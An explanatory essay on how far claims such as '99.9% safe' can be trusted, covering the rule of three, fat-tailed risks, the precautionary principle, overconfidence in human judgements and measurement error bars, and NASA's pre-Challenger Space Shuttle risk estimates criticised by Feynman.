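# Precaution under fat-tailed risk and the limits of claims such as "99.9% safe"

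## Confidence levels, fat tails and the precautionary principle

Engineers, drug companies and banks often state that something is 99% or 99.9% safe, and other people rely on that figure to decide whether to license it, use it or live next to it. The figure is the claim's stated confidence level. How far anyone can trust it depends on the data, the statistical model and the reasoning behind it. Any of these can be wrong, and the chance of that may well be larger than the risk the claim describes. If there is a one in fifty chance of a serious mistake in the calculation, a calculated risk of one in a thousand gives little information about the real risk.

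Tail risk, the risk from rare and extreme outcomes, makes the problem worse because past data contain few or no examples of them. One response is a precautionary principle, a rule that allows or requires protective action before science has established the harm. International declarations have contained versions of it since the 1980s. Critics point to the costs and new risks that precaution can bring.

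### What "99.9% safe" can mean

The phrase "99.9% safe" is ambiguous. It can mean that a device works on 999 of every 1,000 uses. For a dam, it more likely means a 99.9% chance of getting through a year without a collapse. In finance it usually refers to a quantile, the value that an outcome stays below with a given probability. A bank with enough capital to cover the 99.9% quantile of its yearly losses should run out in one year in a thousand. International bank rules aim for this standard. A statistician may instead mean 99.9% confidence that the failure rate lies below some bound, which could be 0.01% or 10%.

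The difference between a risk per use and a risk per year matters because risk accumulates with exposure. If each use fails with probability p, and uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, this is 9.5% over 100 uses and about 63% over 1,000. Keeping the total risk at 0.1% over 1,000 uses requires a device that fails about once in a million uses. A risk of 0.1% per year grows to only about 8% over eighty years.

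All of this assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that one unit in a thousand leaves the factory with a defect that makes it fail on first use, while the other 999 never fail. A buyer then runs a 0.1% risk on the first use and no further risk on the next 999. The makers of this product and of the device that fails at random could both advertise a 99.9% success rate on first use, but over 1,000 uses a buyer of the randomly failing device would face more than 600 times the risk.

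### The rule of three

Testing can support a claim about a failure rate, and a short calculation gives the number of trials it takes. Suppose that n trials pass without a failure. The true failure rate p may still be above zero, since a device that fails rarely will often get through n trials by luck. The chance of that luck is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper bound, one looks for the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

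(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons were reporting series with no deaths or even no complications. Drug regulators also require the rule for side effects that no trial participant suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

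For a device claimed to be "at least 99.9% reliable", p is 0.001, and the exact formula gives 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the same claim requires about 4,740 trials in total.

People easily confuse the confidence level of a test with the reliability threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), which sets out a method for certifying software agents that learn by trial and error, uses the confidence level to cover the statistical uncertainty of a finite test and the reliability threshold to express how much risk the user will tolerate. Only 66 trials without failure are needed for 99.9% confidence that a device works at least 90% of the time, so a seller could advertise "99.9%" for a device shown to be only 90% reliable. Some engineers avoid this confusion by setting the two percentages equal, a convention called assurance, which *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure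 Experiments* (2023) traces to Fulton. An assurance of 99.9% would take 6,905 trials without failure.

The upper bound is also different from a best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson use the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors and sees no harm in the first 100. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk. The real risk is probably much lower, and for comparing treatments they propose the estimate 2/(5n), which gives 0.4% for n = 100. That estimate seems right for a doctor choosing between two procedures, but a safety claim should use the upper bound because the claim is about what the evidence excludes.

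The derivation assumes independent trials under unchanged conditions, and in practice this assumption is where it most often fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers the case where success on one test makes success on the next more likely. In an extreme case, a tester runs 3,000 trials that consist of 300 different situations repeated ten times each, and the program always responds to the same situation in the same way. The test then contains only 300 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, ten times the bound that 3,000 independent trials would give. Changed conditions are a bigger problem, because no number of trials on dry roads can bound the failure rate in snow.

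### Thin and fat tails

The rule of three is based on the number of failures, not their size. That is reasonable enough for a parachute. For floods, wars, epidemics and market crashes, size is most of what matters, so the shape of the distribution is relevant.

In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of an event falls so fast with its size that no single event dominates the total. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the probability of a normally distributed value more than three standard deviations above the average at 0.00135, or about one in 740. For a value more than six above, the probability is about one in a billion, which is lower by a factor of 1.4 million.

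In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of an event falls slowly as its size increases, and one event can dominate the total. The usual example is the power law, in which the probability of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−α) once x is large. A lower tail exponent α means a fatter tail. With an exponent of 2, each doubling of x divides the probability of exceeding it by four. In Taleb's illustration, if one person in 1,000 has more than $4 million, then one in 4,000 has more than $8 million and one in 16,000 has more than $16 million.

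Two risks can both be "99.9% safe" and still differ greatly in how large losses are beyond the limit. Suppose one risk is normally distributed with a mean of zero, the other follows a power law with exponent 2, and both have the same 99.9% quantile, so each exceeds that limit one time in a thousand. The chance of a loss more than twice the limit is about one in three billion for the normal risk and one in 4,000 for the power law. When losses exceed the limit, they average 1.09 times the limit for the normal risk and twice the limit for the power law. If the power law's exponent is 1.25 instead, they average five times the limit.

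A short record from a fat-tailed process usually looks calmer than the process is. Much of the long-run average comes from events so rare that most samples contain none of them. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, works out how much a sample can be expected to miss. For a power law with exponent α, the expected share of the true average that lies beyond the largest of n observations is

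Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, which stays close to 1 here. With an exponent of 1.25, that is 37% of the average after 100 observations and still 23% after 1,000. With an exponent of 2 it is under 3% after 1,000. For a normal distribution the hidden part is negligible next to ordinary sampling error. Curiously, the chance that the next observation sets a new record is 1/(n + 1) for any continuous distribution, whatever its tail. Fat tails change the margin by which it does so.

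In simulations with a tail exponent of 1.25 and 1,000 observations, Taleb found that the sample average was too low about 80% of the time. The other samples happen to contain a giant event and overshoot by enough that the errors cancel out over many samples, but this is little help to a regulator or an insurer who has only one sample.

Clauset (2019), for example, analysed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.53, which is so low that the fitted curve has no finite average. A large war, meaning one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, broke out every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which nothing changes, drawing each war's size at random from the whole record, and 62%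 of them contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the second period. That period could therefore be due to chance, though many people read it as a lasting change. By his calculation, the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from chance. He rules out a dramatic change since 1945, but not a smaller one.

One enormous event is enough to reject a thin tail, but no run of quiet years can establish one unless someone understands the mechanism well enough to rule out enormous events. In his book, Taleb says that a fat-tailed process can pass for a thin-tailed one for a long time, but the reverse hardly ever happens.

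### Known odds, uncertain odds and unmodelled possibilities

A roulette wheel's construction fixes its odds, so a casino can correctly state a 99.9% quantile for the night's losses. Few safety claims are like this. More often, somebody has to estimate the odds from data or choose a distribution, so the odds themselves are uncertain. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can quantify the likelihood of a danger, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, argues that fat tails blur this distinction. Tail events are rare, so the data seldom include any, and an analyst cannot tell how quickly the tail tapers off or whether it is fat at all. Analysts may have to treat even a thin-tailed process as fat-tailed in practice, because errors in estimating its parameters add to the chance of an extreme result.

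Even a tiny doubt that a distribution is normal can become near-certainty after one extreme event. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two partners called its losses a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the expected result, according to Taleb. The probability of such an event is about one in 10^23 under a normal distribution and one in 203 under a fat-tailed alternative with exponent 2. Taleb uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, to update the beliefs of an observer who starts out 99.9999% sure that the normal distribution is correct and leaves one chance in a million for the alternative. After the event, the observer should put the probability that the normal distribution was correct at about 2 in 10^15. Comparing only two candidates is artificial, but almost any other alternative would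 lead to the same conclusion.

Other possibilities appear in no model, so the analysis gives them no probability: a failure nobody listed, a sensor wired to the wrong channel, a data file from another experiment. In *Honest confidence sets under experiment-level failure*, Han, Cheng and Jing (2026) studied how such failures affect confidence intervals in two textbook problems, estimating the mean of a normal distribution and the upper end of a uniform one. They assumed that the whole experiment may have failed, with a probability up to some limit, and that a failed experiment can produce any data. They proved that if this limit is at least as large as the interval's permitted error probability, no fixed rule for turning data into an interval can guarantee anything narrower than the full range of values considered possible at the outset.

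A 95% confidence interval may be wrong at most 5% of the time. If the experiment has a 5% chance of failing, and there are any data for which the rule for computing the interval gives a wrong answer, a failed experiment might produce exactly those data every time and use up the whole 5%. The rule must then never err when the experiment works, and the only rule that never errs is one that always includes every possible value, however much data we collect.

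This is a worst case, since real failures are not chosen to exploit the weak spot of a statistical procedure. Han and colleagues also show a way round the result, in which the analyst occasionally, at random, reports the full range regardless of the data. Intervals then shrink as data accumulate, though more slowly than usual. The guarantee holds on average over many experiments, but the method does not reveal whether a particular one failed. At 99.9% confidence the allowed error is one in a thousand, so anyone who wants the guarantee from an ordinary interval must first show that the chance of a botched experiment is below one in a thousand, which few laboratories could do.

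### The precautionary principle and ruin

People still have to make decisions when nobody can establish the odds, and much then depends on what counts as a reason to wait. The best-known answer is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, each state should take precautions as far as it is able. If the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, a state may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify delaying "cost-effective" protection.

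Lawyers and philosophers usually treat this as the model of a weak version of the precautionary principle. It removes one excuse for inaction but does not require any particular measure. It applies only to serious or irreversible damage, and the words "cost-effective" leave room to decline a measure that costs too much.

Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The usual example is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which applies to any "threats of harm to human health or the environment", has no clause about cost, and makes the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public" responsible for the proof. Before Rio, the UN General Assembly had already declared in its *World Charter for Nature* (1982) that activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand the potential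 adverse effects. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version and defines it by the shifted burden of proof on safety. Many other versions fall between the weak and strong ones. *Precautions & nature*, an essay hostile to the principle, says there are twenty or more definitions, not all of them compatible.

The burden of proof can decide a dispute over a product's safety. If 100 trials of a new product have passed without harm, the maker cannot show that the risk is any lower than 3%, and an opponent cannot show that it is above zero, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. A strong version of the precautionary principle also needs a maximum acceptable risk to be workable, because the bound 3/n never reaches zero and no amount of testing can prove that a product is perfectly safe. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the Wingspread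 Statement specifies one.

Some losses need separate treatment because the system exposed to them cannot recover. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) defines such a loss as ruin. A gambler who has lost his whole fortune cannot win it back by playing on, and an extinct species does not return. Even a very bad harvest is not ruin if the farm can plant again next year.

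When ruin is possible, a group's average result is a poor guide to what happens to one person who takes the same risk repeatedly. Taleb compares a hundred people who each spend one day in a casino with one person who goes for a hundred days. If the 28th visitor goes bankrupt, the 29th can still play, and the casino's average takings describe the group well enough. But a single gambler who goes bankrupt on day 28 cannot continue. Small risks of ruin therefore accumulate with repeated exposure, and later gains cannot offset them. At one in ten thousand per exposure, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 exposures and 95% after 30,000. The 2014 paper concludes that a genuine risk of total ruin should count as inevitable.

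That conclusion holds if the exposures continue and the risk of each stays roughly the same. If each exposure carries half the risk of the one before, starting from one in ten thousand, the total risk never exceeds one in five thousand. So a society that learns quickly enough from its narrow escapes might run such risks for a very long time. But a society cannot learn from the ruin that destroys it, and one that still exists will have a clean record whether or not its risks are falling. The 2014 paper therefore applies its strong version of the precautionary principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. In those cases it would forbid an action without "scientific near-certainty about its safety". Where harm is local and recoverable, it allows the decision to be made by weighing costs and benefits as usual.

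## How often near-certain judgements and measurements are wrong

A person is well calibrated if 90% of the statements they make with 90% confidence turn out to be true, and 99.9% of those they make with 99.9% confidence. Psychologists have tested people's calibration with quiz questions, and researchers can check old scientific measurements against newer ones. In both cases, moderate confidence tends to be much better calibrated than extreme confidence.

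### Odds of a million to one

The best-known experiments on extreme confidence are in *Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977). In the first experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that each answer was right. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right roughly 70% to 85% of the time.

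Some participants may have been unused to probabilities, so the next experiment used odds. People saw more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. They said which killed more Americans and gave the odds that they were right. Up to about 3 to 1, the odds matched the results fairly well. Beyond that, accuracy rose much more slowly than the odds. At odds of 100 to 1, people were right 73% of the time. Between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time, so odds of 6 to 1 or 9 to 1 would have been accurate. Another group first heard a twenty-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities. When its members gave odds of 1,000 to 1, which is 99.9% confidence, they were wrong about one time in six, so the accurate odds were about 5 to 1.

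The researchers also asked 42 people whether they would bet on the answers they had rated at odds of 50 to 1 or more, on terms that would be fair if those odds were accurate. All but three said yes. When 19 others were offered the bet for real money, 13 accepted. About 12% of the answers at those odds were wrong, and all 13 lost, but the researchers let them keep their money.

People are also overconfident when they give a range for an unknown number. Alpert and Raiffa reported in 1969 that when people gave ranges that were supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true value, twice as many true values fell outside as inside. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), discusses this result and reprints a graph from a 1977 study in which Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven well-known engineers how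 high a test embankment on soft clay could go before it failed. None of the engineers' 50% ranges contained the height at which it failed. This was a single embankment, though, and the same peculiarity of the clay may have misled all seven.

When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the true value should fall outside it only 2% of the time. In laboratory studies it fell outside 5% to 50% of the time, according to *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft by the US Climate Change Science Program.

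The psychologist Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued in 1991 that the choice of questions produces much of this overconfidence. People who don't know an answer rely on cues that usually work, for example that a city with a well-known football team is probably large. Quiz writers favour questions where these cues fail. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy on average when the researchers drew pairs of German cities at random and asked which was larger, but the same people were overconfident on ordinary quiz questions. Other researchers found that people are underconfident when the questions are easy enough.

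This criticism probably explains part of the 1977 result. People judge how common a cause of death is partly by how easily they recall examples, and, as CCSP notes, the news covers every case of botulism but few strokes. The criticism is less reassuring for safety claims, because a new technology is also a case in which familiar cues may fail, and it is not a random sample from familiar cases.

### The record of error bars

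Unlike quiz participants, who have only their memories, physicists have instruments and repeated readings, and they publish each result with an error bar, a range that shows its uncertainty. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared such results with later, better values. Its "surprise index" is the share of results that differ from the later value by more than 2.3 of the older result's standard deviations. If errors followed a normal distribution with the stated width, the index would be 2%.

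Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% were wrong. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share that were wrong ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) summarise the range as about 10% to 40% in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*.

The speed of light is a well-known example. Physicists published recommended values with error bars meant to cover every source of uncertainty. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, those error bars did not include today's value. They extended one standard deviation on each side, so occasional misses were expected, but not such a long run of them. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements clustered around a value 17 kilometres per second too low, according to *Escape from Zanzibar*. Some physicists suggested that the speed of light was changing.

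The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, takes a more favourable view of its records, saying that they mostly show "a dull progression toward greater precision", with central values close to the first ones. The blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) disputes the word "dull". It grants that newer constants seem to have stayed closer to their present values than older ones, though they may just have had less time to move.

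### What a 99.9% interval covers in practice

Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, examined a much larger sample of about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. They came from medical trials, particle physics, nuclear physics and comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing each other's results. Each quantity had at least five measurements with stated uncertainties. Bailey did not need to know the true values, because he compared the measurements of each quantity with each other in pairs. For two results x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated

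z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one team reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, the difference is 20 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so z, the difference divided by the combined uncertainty, is 4. If the stated uncertainties are accurate and the errors are normally distributed, z should exceed 3 in 0.27% of pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than 1, 2, 3 and 5 combined uncertainties.

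| | z > 1 | z > 2 | z > 3 | z > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |

The researchers' stated uncertainties are a reasonable guide to ordinary errors but almost useless for calculating the odds of an extreme one. In medicine, differences above one combined uncertainty were only about 1.5 times as common as they should have been. Differences above two were four times as common, above three 27 times, and above five about 35,000 times.

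The same data show how often a nominal 99.9% interval fails. Under a normal distribution, such an interval extends 3.29 standard uncertainties to each side. Bailey found that a Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, fits the real differences far better. For medicine, the fitted curve has a tail exponent of 3.3 and is 1.18 times as wide as it should be. Dividing 3.29 by 1.18 gives 2.79, and about 6% of a t-distribution with that exponent lies more than 2.79 from zero, so the nominal 99.9% interval covers only about 94% of the differences.

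The calculation gives similar results for particle and nuclear physics, where 6% to 7% of differences fall outside the interval. In the comparisons between laboratories, about 21% do. To cover 99.9% of the differences in medicine, the interval would have to extend about 13 standard uncertainties to each side, four times as far as under a normal distribution.

These figures measure disagreement between two results, either of which may be wrong. They may understate error, because two teams that make the same mistake will agree.

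### Why the error bars are too short

An error bar can only allow for errors that somebody has thought of. Youden (1961) noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that laboratories often based their error estimates on a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series shows how much the readings scatter, but not whether a systematic error has shifted them all in the same direction.

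When Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge in 1912 by watching charged oil drops in air, he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Fifteen years later, his result turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations. Measuring more drops would have shrunk his error bar without bringing the result closer to the truth. Bailey gives more recent examples. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a ring that held samples in place slowly slipped over 35 years and distorted several measurements of radioactive half-lives. A German team's value for the strength of gravity differed from the accepted one by 50 standard deviations, and it took eight years to find the mistaken assumption behind it. Other errors are plain blunders, as when one laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

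Better instruments do not make stated uncertainties more reliable. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, followed measurements of the neutron's lifetime over the years and found that the errors shrank no faster than the stated uncertainties. As an instrument becomes more precise, flaws once too small to notice become large compared with the error bar.

Independent repetition would expose many systematic errors, but scientists often share methods, equipment and expectations. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements all differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff report that nobody had found an explanation in the experimental procedures. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time are more likely to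 agree, which is known as the bandwagon effect, but did not find this effect in the medical data.

People also look harder for mistakes when a result seems wrong. If a physicist gets a surprising value, she checks the wiring and the code and corrects any mistake she finds. If the value looks right, she may not check, even though a mistake may have brought it closer to what she expected. In Bailey's simple model of this process, a team notices a systematic error only if its checks disagree by more than the stated uncertainty. The model reproduces the fat tails he observed if each measurement receives only a few independent checks.

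Selective publication is a less likely cause of the extreme disagreements. If errors were normally distributed, journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false result they published at five standard deviations. General overconfidence that makes everyone's error bars too short by the same factor does not explain the disagreements, because it would widen the normal curve but leave its tails thin.

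Great care makes large errors rarer. Bailey found a tail exponent of about 10 when six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass. With that exponent, a nominal 99.9% interval would fail about 0.4% of the time, only four times the stated rate. But when the same laboratories analysed chemicals, such as the mercury in salmon, the exponent was about 2, which means large errors were more common.

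### Where extreme confidence is justified

Some experts are well calibrated. Hammitt and Shlyakhter's main example is weather forecasters, whose probabilities of rain match how often it rains. Forecasters make many similar predictions and soon learn whether they were right. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. Doctors were reasonably accurate in estimating their patients' chances of survival, though they do not routinely put numbers on those chances. But financial analysts substantially overestimated how fast company earnings would grow.

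People learn from feedback of this kind much faster about common events than about rare ones. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day has plenty of evidence within a year of whether that figure is right. If she instead predicts each day, with 99.9% certainty, that some event won't happen, she will need more than eight years without a miss to collect the roughly 3,000 trials required by the rule of three. Few engineers or regulators see that many outcomes of their own judgements.

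A tiny probability can nevertheless be well founded without a long record if people understand the process that generates it. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, so someone with one ticket can be more than 99.9999% confident of losing. Frequent overconfidence therefore doesn't justify capping all confidence at 99.9%. If every combination had a 0.1% chance of winning, the expected number of winning combinations would be almost 14,000, but each draw has exactly one.

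The odds in a lottery depend on a fair draw. In 1980 the host of Pennsylvania's daily lottery and several accomplices weighted the balls so that only 4s and 6s were likely to come up, and the winning number was 666. Having only two likely digits for each of the three places raised the chance of that number from one in 1,000 to about one in eight.

The fraud made winning less likely for most players. Anyone who had picked 123, for example, now had almost no chance. A hidden flaw in a lottery can raise the odds of some tickets only by lowering those of others, so someone who picks a number at random can ignore it. Flaws in a safety calculation need not balance out. An analyst who overlooks a way a machine can fail will, other things being equal, always underestimate the risk.

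## The Space Shuttle: a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000

In the early 1980s, managers at NASA, the US space agency, put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about one in 100,000 per flight. The Shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that took off with three main engines, a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. When it first launched in 1981, NASA assured the public that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. On 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and discussed the managers' figure in an appendix to its report.

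### Where the figure came from

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, estimated the reliability of solid-fuel rockets by counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 failed, or about 1 in 24. That count includes the first flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since the Shuttle had two boosters, a rate of 1 in 50 per booster means a booster would fail on about 1 Shuttle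 flight in 25.

NASA officials rejected this comparison in a 1985 safety analysis for plutonium-powered space probes that the Shuttle was going to launch. They argued that Ullian's rockets were unmanned, whereas the Shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials seem to have concluded that the Shuttle was very safe because a vehicle with a crew needs to be, reasoning that would apply equally to a bad design.

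The officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. According to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, NASA dropped mathematical risk analysis during the Apollo moon programme because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, and then designed the Shuttle without any. The engineers' judgement did not support the managers' figure either. For the main engines alone, management put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

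Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half of that period and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise in 500 missions per engine. The Shuttle had three engines but could survive some engine failures, so he concluded that the risk of the engines causing a mission to fail was unlikely to be below 1 in 500.

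### What the flight record could show

Before Challenger's last launch, 24 Shuttle flights in a row had succeeded. By the rule of three, that record excludes only a loss rate above about 12%. Excluding a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a loss, or 820 years of daily launches.

Those 24 flights also provided almost no evidence about whether the managers or the engineers were right. The chance that all 24 would succeed was 99.98% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, and still 79% if it was 1 in 100. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely should have been only 56% sure after the 24 flights that the managers were right. After the 25th flight failed, that probability should have fallen to about one in 800.

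NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two, the second being Columbia in 2003. If the risk were 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be about one in a million, compared with about 39% if the risk were 1 in 100. The observed rate is 1 in 67.5, but two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

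### The case for the managers' figure

The best argument for the managers is that unmanned rockets were the wrong comparison. People inspect a rocket more carefully when it will carry a crew, and no crew had died in flight aboard an American spacecraft before Challenger. And nobody could have run enough tests to confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000, so such a claim has to be based on an understanding of the machine.

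Care seems to have made the boosters more reliable. One of the first 50 failed, which happens to match Feynman's rate for mature rockets. NASA then redesigned them and flew another 220 without a failure. If the failure rate had stayed at 1 in 50, the chance of no failures would have been about 1%, so the redesigned boosters were very probably more reliable than typical rockets.

The managers' figure required a far larger improvement than this. To get from 1 in 25 flights to 1 in 100,000, extra care would have to prevent 3,999 of every 4,000 booster failures, and nothing else on the Shuttle could ever fail. The record of crewed flight was much too short to support that claim. Adding the roughly thirty earlier American crewed flights to the Shuttle's first 24 lowers the upper bound on the loss rate only to about 5%.

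Feynman also answered the point about testing. He argued that NASA would see a long string of perfect flights if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, but would see near-failures within a reasonable number of flights if it were much higher. NASA had already seen near-failures.

### How near-failures became evidence of safety

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. On some flights hot gas eroded the rings or leaked past them, though the design called for no erosion. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, including each of the final ten. Managers repeatedly accepted the problem, partly because the earlier flights had come back safely.

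On a flight in January 1985, the erosion reached one third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman called this a strange use of the term. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load to allow for unexpected loads or weak material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

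Officials also relied on a formula that engineers had fitted to erosion data. Some data points were twice as high as the fitted curve, so a ring with a predicted erosion of one third of its radius could lose two thirds from this scatter alone. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable because it depended on holes in the putty that protected the joint.

When a machine survives an anomaly, the anomaly shows that it behaves in a way its designers did not expect, which should raise the estimate of the risk. The survival should lower the estimate, but usually by much less. Fourteen flights with seal problems and no loss rule out only risks above 19% per such flight. The managers gave weight to the survival and very little to the unexpected behaviour. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

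He found a similar decline in standards for the main engines. NASA had originally adopted a civil aviation rule that required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. Aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Blades in the Shuttle's fuel pumps began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. It then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure. Since no blade had broken, it treated the cracks as a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem.

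The team that checked the flight software did the opposite. Programmers tested each new line of code, then each module, then the whole system, and a separate group tried to find faults in the finished product as if it were a customer. An error found at this last stage could not hurt anyone, but the team considered it very serious and traced its origin. Only about six such errors had been found. Feynman thought the checking was of the highest quality and objected when management suggested that such expensive tests were no longer necessary. Software errors did not cause either of the two Shuttle losses, but Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, describes errors that put crews' lives at risk. His analysis helped persuade NASA to include software in its estimates of the Shuttle's risk.

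### Better methods or hindsight

After Challenger, NASA began to use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the estimated chances of many separate failures into a risk for the whole vehicle. Most of the estimates in the table come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett.

| Estimate | Risk of loss per flight |
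|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA, 1995, for part of the vehicle | 1 in 131 |
| NASA, 1998, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010, full assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
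| NASA, in retrospect, for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Actual losses, all 135 flights | 1 in 67.5 |

In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues drew on the work of almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others to estimate the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They noted that this agreed well with the two losses in 129 flights by then. The agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the analysts already knew about both accidents. NASA's assessments from 1995 and 1998, between the two accidents, were more optimistic than the eventual record.

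Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the later model and thirty years of experience to estimate the risk of earlier flights. The 1 in 12 figure for the first flight comes from this analysis. A newspaper story quoted by Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, gives slightly different figures from the same work: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight.

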